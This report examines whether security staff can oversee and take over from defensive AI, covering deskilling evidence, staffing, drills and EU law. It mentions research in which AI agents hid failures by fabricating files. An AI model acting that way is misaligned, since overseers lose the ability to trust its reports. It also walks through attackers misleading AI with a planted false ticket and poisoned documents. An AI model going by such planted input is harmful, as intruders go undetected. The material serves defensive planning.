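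ISC2 also reports that 89% of respondents have seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes at their organisations. That figure comes from a question about who is accountable when this happens, and it includes everyone who did not answer that they had yet to encounter it. Some of them may have described their employer's policy without having seen a mistake. Almost everyone who uses a tool for a year will see it fail at least once, so the figure shows that mistakes are familiar but not how often they happen.

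The answers on accountability are more worrying. Half of respondents said their organisations hold human decision-makers responsible for wrong outcomes, 21% said it depends on how serious the outcome is, and 18% said accountability was ambiguous or that nobody clearly had it. In addition, 24% said their employers often or very often expect them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it, and another 40% said this happens sometimes. Holding people responsible may make them check the AI's output more carefully, since automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But analysts who can't see the evidence behind the output can't check it, and may find it safer to agree with the AI than to explain later why they overruled it.

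Checking an AI's work may also affect how long people stay in the profession. Among respondents whose stress had risen because of AI, 76% spent more time deciding when to trust it, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. The checking may cause the stress, or stressed teams may have worse tools that need more checking. AI lowered stress for more respondents (48%) than it raised it for (32%). But if checking does wear out the most experienced reviewers, the supply of senior responders could shrink considerably, because it is sensitive to even a small rise in the share who leave each year.

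## Can people take over when the defensive AI fails during an attack?

Most organisations could probably take over from a failed defensive AI within hours, but few could do it fast enough to stop a quick attack. Disconnecting machines is fairly easy once somebody decides to. It takes much longer to notice that the AI has failed and to work out what the intruder has done in the meantime. Both tasks depend on diagnostic skill, which seems to fade sooner than routine skill when a machine does the work.

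### A takeover at the wholesaler

Suppose the food wholesaler has used its defensive AI for two years, under rules that let it isolate office computers on its own but require the senior responder's approval to isolate servers. The AI also reads IT work tickets to tell planned maintenance from an attack. An intruder creates a false ticket saying that a contractor will use the absent administrator's account to move backups overnight. At 2:10 the AI isolates the accounts computer, matches the login on the file server to the ticket and closes the case as an ordinary infection. The times in this example are invented.

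| Step | Finished | People needed | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 3:25 | Analyst on shift | The AI's reports look normal |
| Withdraw the AI's authority | 3:35 | Analyst, with the senior responder on the telephone | Doubt about whether the AI is wrong |
| Rebuild a picture of the intrusion | 4:25 | Senior responder and two analysts | Nobody followed what the AI did that night |
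| Contain by hand | 4:50 | Senior responder, network engineer, operations director | Finding out what each connection is for |
| Remove the intruder | About three weeks later | Three investigators, at least one of them senior | Hidden ways back in |
| Restore service | One to two weeks later | Four or more IT staff, and the people who use each system | Deleted backups and the number of machines |

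This AI kept producing tidy reports, so its failure was less obvious than a complete outage would have been. The analyst learned of the problem only when warehouse staff called to say they could not open the morning's orders. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a similar danger on an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts the documents that an AI assistant reads, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it seems to follow procedure.

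A second AI watching the first might well have believed the same ticket. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes this kind of shared failure. A simple rule that pages a person whenever anyone deletes backups, whatever the AI concludes, would have worked better. If the intruder deleted them at 2:50, the rule would have saved 35 minutes.

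The wholesaler's rules let the analyst switch the AI off, but an analyst who has seen it be right for two years will hesitate. Switching it off also stops its useful work, so new alerts pile up. The analyst then has to check that the computers the AI isolated stay isolated, cancel any actions it has queued, and disable its account in case the intruder controls that too.

The senior responder then starts with almost no knowledge of the situation. The AI has closed 40 cases since midnight, and the false ticket casts doubt on all of them. At three minutes a case, one person would need two hours to review them, and three people would need 40 minutes. The original logs still exist, which is an advantage over a cockpit or a power station, where much of the knowledge of the situation exists only in the operator's head.

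The responder could save about an hour by cutting the offices off from everything else before anyone knows where the intruder is. Almost nobody is in the offices at 3:45, so this would disrupt little work. The responder would need confidence to do it on the basis of one telephone call and a suspicion. Even then, the company would contain the intruder 95 minutes after the first alert, while the average criminal needs about half an hour to reach a second machine.

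The remaining work takes less judgement per hour but many more hours. If the wholesaler has 400 computers and an investigator spends 20 minutes on each, the search takes about 133 hours, or a little over a week for three people. Rebuilding 200 of them at 45 minutes each takes 150 hours, nearly a week for four IT staff. Two or three senior people have to take turns leading day and night for at least the first few days. The wholesaler has only one on call, so it needs an outside firm.

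### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge described most of these difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly in industrial plants such as nuclear reactors, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over is harder than the work the operators used to do. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also develop knowledge of how the plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

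Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge reported that people who ran plants manually came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning acts on minimal information. Asking people to watch closely does not help much, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

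Her advice depended on how quickly a system fails and how costly it is to stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If a failure takes a few minutes, well-practised emergency routines can give operators more time. If it takes seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if none exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The wholesaler can cheaply stop its office network at night, so it could set its warehouse connections to close by default whenever the AI stops working. Closing them at five, when the lorries load, would be much more expensive.

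Bainbridge also observed that operators keep their skills where alarms are frequent, because they get plenty of experience controlling the process in their normal work. An AI that hands over a difficult case every week would therefore leave a team better prepared than an AI that fails every two years. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people.

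Later researchers separated the loss of skill from the loss of "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is happening around them. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from software, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide afterwards. They had taken in the same facts as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. The participants can hardly have lost much skill in such a short experiment, so a skilled responder could have the same difficulty the first time the AI fails.

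Air France flight 447 is a well-known example of automation suddenly handing control to people. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The false speed readings lasted less than a minute, but the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea within five minutes of the autopilot disconnecting, killing all 228 people aboard.

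### The argument applied to AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Someone using an agent must finish a task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the person starts approving them quickly. The paper argues that with less practice at doing the task or thinking critically about it, the person gets worse at judging the agent's work.

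Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If a vendor trains its triage agent on which verdicts analysts accept, and tired analysts accept fluent, confident summaries, the training will favour those summaries over ones that express doubt. The next version's mistakes will then be harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. An AI that did this during an intrusion would delay the first step of a takeover.

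They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt**, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these help, but point out that a person needs the fading skills to use them.
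- **Better-aligned AI will need no overseer.** They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated. In incident response there is a simpler answer, which is that a perfectly well-behaved AI can still lose its connection or believe a false ticket.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence of lost skill comes from fields such as medicine, writing and programming, and supports its general claim unevenly. The objection that the effects are real but modest deserves more weight than Mitchell and colleagues give it, particularly given two newer studies of doctors.

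### Doctors without their AI

The most prominent evidence of deskilling comes from endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel through a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics used the AI on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, although its true size could be between about two and ten points.

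Critics offered other explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors may have been tired or rushed, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had acknowledged the increase and attributed it mainly to Poland suspending its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones.

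The study's results with the AI add to the doubt. In the later period, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the AI, compared with 28.4% in the earlier period without it. In trials, such tools usually raise detection. Unless using the AI made the doctors worse even when they had its help, something else probably lowered the later detection rates both with and without it, although the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

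In a letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest calling the effect "skill reallocation", because doctors who trust a tool to find growths may focus on other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

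Newer studies have not found a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Taishi Okumura and colleagues assessed 53 endoscopists over three years and found no decline in detection without AI, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

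Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills but less so about takeovers, because a responder whose AI fails during an attack is in the same position as the Polish doctors, who were used to AI help and had to work without it that day. The effect could also be larger in security, because an AI that investigates and closes alerts leaves the analyst nothing to practise on, while an endoscopist using AI still does the whole examination.

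### Pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls reasonably well, even though most rarely practised these skills without automation.

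The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that plans and follows the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing with no errors. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to break off the approach.

The researchers also gave the pilots false instrument readings and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When one altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

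The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so the pilots might have made some of these errors anyway. But pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the flight made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that passive monitoring is part of the cause. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their handling skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and recognising abnormal situations.

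The pilot evidence applies to incident response better than the colonoscopy studies do. A responder's equivalent of handling the controls is typing commands or isolating a machine, and written instructions can make up for gaps in those skills. Working out what happened in an intrusion is closer to what the pilots did badly, because it means keeping track of many events, questioning a plausible explanation and checking it against another source. However, pilots have only minutes or seconds, while a responder can often pause to consult a colleague or a log.

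### Learning with AI

People who are still learning may never acquire the skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts involved, reading code and finding errors. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

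Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns of use where people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking, and from 24% to 39% in the three where they relied on the AI to write or repair the code. Each pattern covers only a few people. They also chose how to use the AI themselves, so more skilled programmers may simply have asked better questions.

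Anthropic points out that this matters for oversight, because people need these skills to catch an AI's errors. The result applies fairly well to junior analysts facing a new kind of attack, who also learn by diagnosing faults. But the participants learned for less than an hour, used an old model, GPT-4o, and took the quiz straight afterwards. Most also had at least four years' experience. The trial provides little evidence of what six years of such work would do to a beginner.

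Losing the AI can also affect how hard people try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the better-controlled of two experiments on fractions, some participants had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. On the last three problems they got 71% right, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. They skipped 10% of those problems, compared with 7% for the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%.

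The sudden removal resembles an outage, and the effect appeared after only about 10 to 15 minutes of use. But the participants were online volunteers doing arithmetic for a flat fee and had little reason to persist. A responder whose employer is losing its files has a strong reason to, so the study is weak evidence that security staff would give up.

### Why lost skills can reduce capacity sooner than a missing cohort

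Unlike a cut in junior hiring, deskilling can affect every working senior as soon as the AI takes over the work that keeps them in practice. Under the earlier model's slower assumptions, a country that halved junior hiring took 15 years to go from 10,000 seniors to about 8,050. If hiring instead stays the same, but AI does most investigations and one senior in five can no longer lead a response unaided after two years, the country has 8,000 capable seniors by then. It still employs 10,000, so counts of jobs or vacancies would not show the loss.

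The two losses also compound. If halved hiring leaves 9,150 seniors in year 10 and a fifth of them have lost the ability to lead, about 7,300 can still lead. Juniors would also have weaker mentors and would be learning with AI, so a smaller share might reach senior level.

Nobody has measured deskilling among incident responders, and the one-in-five figure is only an illustration. The loss would probably be smaller at specialist response firms, whose staff see serious intrusions every month, and larger at companies like the wholesaler. It should also be quicker to reverse than a shortage of seniors, because a senior who has lost practice may need months to regain it, whereas a new one takes about six years to train. An organisation that discovers the problem during an attack won't have time for either.

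### Recoveries by hand

No public case yet shows a team taking over from a defensive AI during an intrusion. The closest evidence comes from organisations that lost their computers or security software and had to work by hand.

| Case | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk, shipping, 2017 | Up to about 600 at the main recovery centre | Ten days to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers |
| Norsk Hydro, aluminium, 2019 | Workforce of 35,000, most of it on pen and paper at first | About a week to bring the worst-hit division to 70–80% of normal output, and months to rebuild its systems |
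| Ireland's health service, 2021 | About 15 security staff, with help from contractors and the army | About 130 days to restore nearly all systems |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | No published total | Six days to bring back 97% of affected computers, ten for 99% |

The CrowdStrike failure is the closest precedent for a defensive system breaking down. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update to its security software and withdrew it after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Many could not start normally, so CrowdStrike could not repair them remotely. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. If each computer took one person 15 minutes, the whole repair would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or a working week for 53,000 people. Delta Air Lines reset about 40,000 servers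 by hand and cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days.

The CrowdStrike recovery shows that organisations can find a lot of manual labour at short notice when the task is simple. CrowdStrike published repair instructions within hours, and staff with no security training could follow them. The recovery is weak evidence about whether people can take over from a defensive AI during an attack, because there was no intruder to find and nobody had to judge which information to trust.

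Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, is a better example of an organisation that kept going without its systems. Ransomware struck about 22,000 of its computers at 170 sites in March 2019. The company refused to pay, switched production lines to manual control and brought back some retired workers who remembered how to run them. Their skills helped to save production, as Bainbridge would have predicted, but a company that automates for another twenty years may have no such people to call. Running the plants by hand gave the responders time but could not remove the intruder, and the company also relied on outside experts to rebuild its network.

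The NotPetya malware that hit Maersk looked like ransomware but left no practical way to recover the files. Staff handled bookings by hand while about 400 employees and 200 consultants rebuilt the network, and Maersk's chairman said that volumes fell by only about 20%. The recovery also depended on luck, because the only surviving copy of the records that control access to the network was in a Ghana office that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The case shows how fast a rich company with hundreds of specialists can rebuild, but a wholesaler could not hire 200 consultants overnight.

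The ransomware attack on Ireland's health service on 14 May 2021 comes closest to showing what happens when experienced judgement is missing. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper records. The attackers handed over the decryption key for free within a week, but restoring the systems took until September. A review by the accounting firm PwC found that the service's few security staff lacked the expertise for the work expected of them. The intruder had been in the network for eight weeks. The day before the encryption, the service's antivirus provider emailed the security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the team had the servers restarted.

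## What would keep enough capable overseers available?

Practising without the defensive AI is probably the best remedy, because it takes a company like the food wholesaler about a third of one person's working time and helps within months. Sharing responders between organisations works unless one attack hits many of them at once. Paying employers to train juniors could restore the supply of seniors, but only after about six years. European law requires competent staff in general terms, but none of its main rules explicitly requires an organisation to show that its people can work without the AI.

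### Practice without the AI

Rehearsal could help a team recognise a warning like the one Ireland's health service received the day before attackers encrypted its systems. At the wholesaler, the head of the SOC might hide the AI's reports from the team for six hours, four times a year and without notice. The organisers would plant traces of an invented intrusion in a copy of the logs and time how long the team takes to find them. The AI would keep running, and someone outside the exercise would read its output in case of a real attack.

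In the takeover example, the team needed 75 minutes to notice that the AI was wrong and another 85 to contain the intruder. If an exercise hides the AI, it tests only investigation and containment, because everyone knows the AI is gone. To test whether people notice a failure, the organisers must sometimes leave the AI on and feed it a false maintenance ticket.

The measured times can help the company set limits on what it leaves to the AI alone. If the team needs 85 minutes after noticing a failure, those limits should exclude anything that could not go 85 minutes without the AI. A slow drill could also trigger a re-evaluation under the wholesaler's Security Autonomy Matrix.

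Drills are too rare to keep up everyday skills, so analysts should also investigate some cases by hand, without seeing the AI's verdict. Investigating three random alerts a day at 20 minutes each would take 365 hours a year. Adding four six-hour drills for eight people and some preparation brings the yearly total to about 600 hours. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, three a day would include one only about every nine years. These cases would therefore teach analysts what normal activity looks like, but analysts would still need the drills to practice leading a response.

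Airlines and nuclear plants have required this kind of practice for decades. Under the standard US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every year and complete another check or a simulator course in between. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable speed readings, the situation the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

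American rules for nuclear plant operators are stricter about ordinary practice. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the control room every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to full duty. Operators also take an operating test every year. If the wholesaler's senior responders each had to do 60 hours of hands-on investigation a quarter, a rota of four would spend a combined 960 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job.

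Regulators chose these figures by judgement, and researchers cannot use airline safety records to isolate the effect of one training rule. Research on skills in general supports frequent practice. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies and found that people who had not used a skill for over a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than before. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Many of those participants had only recently learned the skill, so a responder with ten years' experience would probably lose less. The mixed results from endoscopists suggest the same.

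How people practise matters too. In a 2013 study, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had rehearsed for years. The pilots reacted well when an emergency was presented as it usually was in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came as a surprise. A security team that runs the same announced ransomware exercise every spring may get better at that exercise without getting much better at handling an unexpected attack.

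### Autonomy that depends on who is on call

An organisation can also limit what its AI does to what its people can oversee. Similarly, a US nuclear plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift, though it is allowed to fall short for up to two hours when someone is unexpectedly absent. In 1981, the FAA limited flights because it had too few air traffic controllers.

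Keeping a senior responder on duty at all times takes more senior responders than most companies employ. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them after holidays, illness and training, so covering one position takes about five people.

| Cover by senior responders | Seniors needed | Cost at $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One on call from home, each person one week in four | 4 | $800,000 |
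| Two on call from home, each person one week in four | 8 | $1.6 million |
| One awake and at work at all times | 6 | $1.2 million |

A second person on call can prevent most missed calls. If the senior on call misses one call in twenty, and the AI or the analyst calls 50 times a year, two or three calls a year go unanswered. Adding a backup who misses calls at the same rate reduces that to about one every eight years, provided that the two do not miss calls for the same reason. A rota of four can handle only one serious incident at a time, because three people take turns leading the response and the fourth covers everything else without relief.

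A rule that cut the AI's authority to contain intruders whenever the wholesaler could not reach a senior would help attackers, because containment becomes more urgent when approval will take longer. By the earlier break-even formula, if waiting six minutes for approval adds $100,000 of expected damage, the AI should isolate the warehouse server without asking when it is at least 38% sure of an intrusion. If nobody can approve for two hours and the expected damage from waiting rises to $600,000, the threshold falls to about 9%.

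The limit should therefore apply to work that can wait. The wholesaler might use these rules:

| Seniors who can respond within 15 minutes | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Two or more | Everything in the normal rules |
| One | No software fixes or firewall changes, even with approval, except to contain an intruder |
| None | Isolate office computers as usual. Keep alerts involving administrator accounts open until a senior returns. Close the warehouse connections if an intruder seems to have reached a server |

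The last entry follows Bainbridge's advice to shut down automatically when a shutdown costs little. The cost to the wholesaler depends on the hour, so the operations director has to agree to the shutdown beforehand. The AI's permissions would also have to change automatically when nobody confirms the start of an on-call shift. Otherwise a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to leave them unchanged.

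Staffing limits should count analysts as well, because someone has to reverse the AI's mistakes. *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel, who suggests that leaders might accept one or two per cent of automatic actions being wrong. A security provider whose AI takes 1,000 actions a day would then have 10 to 20 to undo. At 15 minutes each, that would take two and a half to five hours, and a sudden tenfold rise in attacks would require more analysts than the provider has on shift.

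No one seems to have tested staffing-based limits on defensive AI. Their main benefit may be making shortages visible. A company that loses a senior responder today often notices nothing, but under these limits its software updates would stop.

### Sharing responders in a widespread attack

A retainer is a contract in which a response firm promises to help a customer within a set time. It suits a company that needs a senior responder for two weeks every two years. If the wholesaler paid for 100 hours a year at $400 an hour, the retainer would cost $40,000, a twentieth of what a rota of four would cost.

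A firm can honor a retainer only if it has responders free. A firm with 30 responders that sends three to each intrusion can handle ten at once, however many retainers it has sold. Customers, insurers and regulators could ask how many retainers the firm has sold per responder and where each customer stands in the queue. A firm would probably charge more for a guaranteed place, and that price would give a fair idea of what keeping responders ready costs.

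The EU is funding a shared Cybersecurity Reserve of responders from private firms to support critical organisations during significant or large-scale incidents. The European Commission announced €36 million for it in *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the Reserve and assesses requests from national authorities. A graphic from ENISA (2025) shows the Reserve running from 2025 to 2027, with a possible extension.

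At an assumed €2,000 a day, €36 million would buy 18,000 days of work. Removing the intruder from the wholesaler took three investigators three weeks, or 45 working days, so the Reserve could pay for about 400 such cases, a useful number in an ordinary year. The Kaseya ransomware attack of 2021 reached at least 800 businesses in one weekend. Most were small and would have needed less help, but 800 cases of the wholesaler's size would need 36,000 days of work, twice what the budget would buy, and 2,400 investigators at once.

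The shortage of people is a better reason to doubt the Reserve than its funding. ComplexDiscovery calls the funding more symbolic than structural and compares it with the estimated $10 billion of damage from NotPetya, which is a little unfair because the Reserve pays for responders and does not compensate victims. The money buys priority with firms whose other customers may be under attack as well. When several requests arrive together, the rules favour organisations that EU law classes as essential over those it classes as important, such as a food wholesaler. Ukraine, which faces constant attacks, has also been able to call on the Reserve since June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

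The Reserve may do more good between crises. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the contracts allow the agency to convert unused responder days into preparedness services. These could include drills without AI, run by people who handle serious intrusions every month.

Volunteers are a cheaper reserve. Estonia organised a volunteer cyber unit within its national defence league after the 2007 cyberattacks on the country. Michigan founded a civilian corps in 2013, and Ohio and Texas later set up similar bodies. At first, Michigan's volunteers could deploy only if the governor declared a state of emergency. That never happened, and a 2017 law loosened the condition. Many of these volunteers have full-time security jobs, and their employers will want them back during a widespread attack.

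The best evidence that shared response can cope with simultaneous attacks comes from Texas. On 16 August 2019, ransomware struck 22 local governments, apparently through a shared IT provider. State agencies, the National Guard and a response team from the Texas A&M university system responded together and cleared every site to begin recovery within about a week. The state had planned for such an attack and had enough responders for 22 small organisations, but an attack on several hundred would probably have exceeded the same teams' capacity.

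Planners can easily overestimate these reserves by counting the same people twice. Suppose a country lists 500 responders at private firms, 150 in its government reserve and 100 volunteers. If the reserve consists of the firms' own staff and 60 of the volunteers also work for those firms, the country has 540 responders instead of 750. A national register that counts each person once would be cheap and would show which organisations need a plan for managing without outside help, though it would not add any responders.

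### Paying for new seniors

None of these measures replaces the seniors who retire. Venables wants organisations to develop juniors' judgement without relying on years of routine work, and to build AI tools that coach people as well as automate tasks. He expects the remaining juniors to move to mid-level work faster, and seniors to spend more time developing others. Cicero would redesign junior jobs around auditing and tuning the AI.

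A coaching tool might ask a junior for a verdict and reasons before it shows its own, then point out any log entry the junior missed. A trial by Shen and Tamkin gives this idea some support, since programmers who asked for explanations scored better on a quiz. Those programmers chose to ask, though, so a tool that forces everyone to think first may help less. SOCs that pay analysts for speed will also be tempted to turn the coaching off.

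Even with coaching, each employer has a reason to leave training to others. Security Magazine concludes that entry-level paths will survive only if today's security leaders decide to protect them. Some will, but each company that does so bears a cost that its competitors avoid.

The company in the earlier example lost $400,000 on training ten juniors because four of the six who became seniors left. Public policy could eliminate that loss in several ways.

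A **subsidy** of $40,000 per junior would let the company break even, but much of the money would go to employers who would have trained people anyway. If a government subsidised 1,000 juniors and 800 of them would have found a post without the subsidy, it would spend $40 million to gain 200 juniors and about 120 seniors. Each additional senior would cost about $333,000, slightly more than the $300,000 a senior is worth to an employer, so the subsidy makes sense only if responders also protect people other than their employers. They probably do, since an intruder who gets into one company often uses that access to reach its customers.

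A **levy** would raise the money from employers who do not train. Since 2017, British employers with annual pay bills above £3 million have paid 0.5% of the excess, and they can spend that money on apprenticeships. About 495,000 people started apprenticeships in England in the year before the levy, and about 376,000 in the year after. Other changes to apprenticeships at the time contributed to the fall, but many employers also spent the money on existing staff, often on higher-level courses. A levy for security would need to reserve its funds for newcomers and spend more on supervised investigations than on courses.

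A **transfer payment** would charge the employer that recruits a newly trained senior. If the first company received $100,000 for each of the four who left, it would break even, and each new employer would still gain $200,000. Similarly, in international football, clubs that trained a young player receive part of later transfer fees. In security, the fee might discourage employers from hiring newly trained seniors and lower those seniors' pay. Contracts that make employees repay the cost of their training are worse, because they charge the person with the least money. California has restricted such contracts since January 2026.

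**Contract terms** may be the most practical option, because governments buy a lot of security services. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered American clean energy projects much larger tax credits if apprentices worked a set share of the construction labour hours, which later rose to 15%. A government could similarly require its security providers to have supervised staff with less than three years' experience do a tenth of the investigation hours. Private customers are less likely to ask for this, since each would prefer an experienced investigator on its case. The clause would have to count investigations rather than job titles, or providers could meet it with juniors who only approve the AI's verdicts.

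Any of these would take until the early 2030s to produce seniors. By then AI may be able to do much more of the work, so a government should choose a scheme it can scale down. Paying for supervised practice would probably still be worthwhile, because even a smaller group of more capable overseers would need it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit duties of human oversight, but they apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

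These duties will probably not apply to most defensive AI. The relevant high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, and Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended only for cybersecurity. Under the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI that monitors a power grid's network for intruders falls outside the category. The Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

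The grid example leaves some doubt because that AI only alerts staff and operates separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An AI that could disconnect a pumping station's controllers might cut off a town's water by mistake. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component partly as one whose malfunction endangers people or property. Lawyers could argue that the pumping station AI qualifies, although the recital suggests it does not.

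Even where the duties apply, they will not start until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments postponed them for this category from August 2026. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless the provider substantially modifies them.

One duty does cover ordinary defensive AI. Employers must support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills to use AI systems and understand their risks. Until July they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it. The amended rule does not require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level, so a short course might satisfy it. Such a course seems unlikely to prepare an analyst to reject a false all-clear.

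NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, does more for oversight capacity, although it doesn't mention AI oversight. It covers 18 sectors and applies to large food wholesalers. If the wholesaler were in the EU, it would have to handle incidents, plan for continuity and train its staff, and its directors would have to oversee these measures. The directive leaves most of the details to each country.

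A European Commission regulation (2024) sets more specific rules for cloud companies, managed security providers and some other digital businesses. They must give incident roles to competent employees, test their response procedures at planned intervals, and have at least partial backup for staff with the necessary "responsibility, authority and competence". Their recovery tests must cover the knowledge people need as well as the copies of data. A regulator could reasonably read these requirements as a duty to have more than one person who can take over from the AI. The regulation also requires these businesses to automate monitoring as far as feasible, and those people would have to handle the failures of that automation.

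DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, has the strongest testing rules. Most firms must train their staff and test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, including by switching to backup systems. The most important firms must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years, without telling the defenders beforehand. A bank whose plans cover the loss of its defensive AI should therefore practise working without it. Supervisors could make that explicit by asking testers to disable or deceive the AI during one of these attacks and report how long the staff took to respond.

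These laws also increase demand for scarce staff. ENISA (2025) cites its earlier survey, in which 89% of organisations said they would need more security staff to comply with NIS2. Many of those recruits will probably write policies and prepare for audits, since compliance is the part of the field where American job advertisements have grown most. Legislators could still require tested takeover skills as well. Proposed amendments to NIS2 were still under negotiation in June, according to ISC2 (2026), and member states will have a year after adoption to put them into national law.
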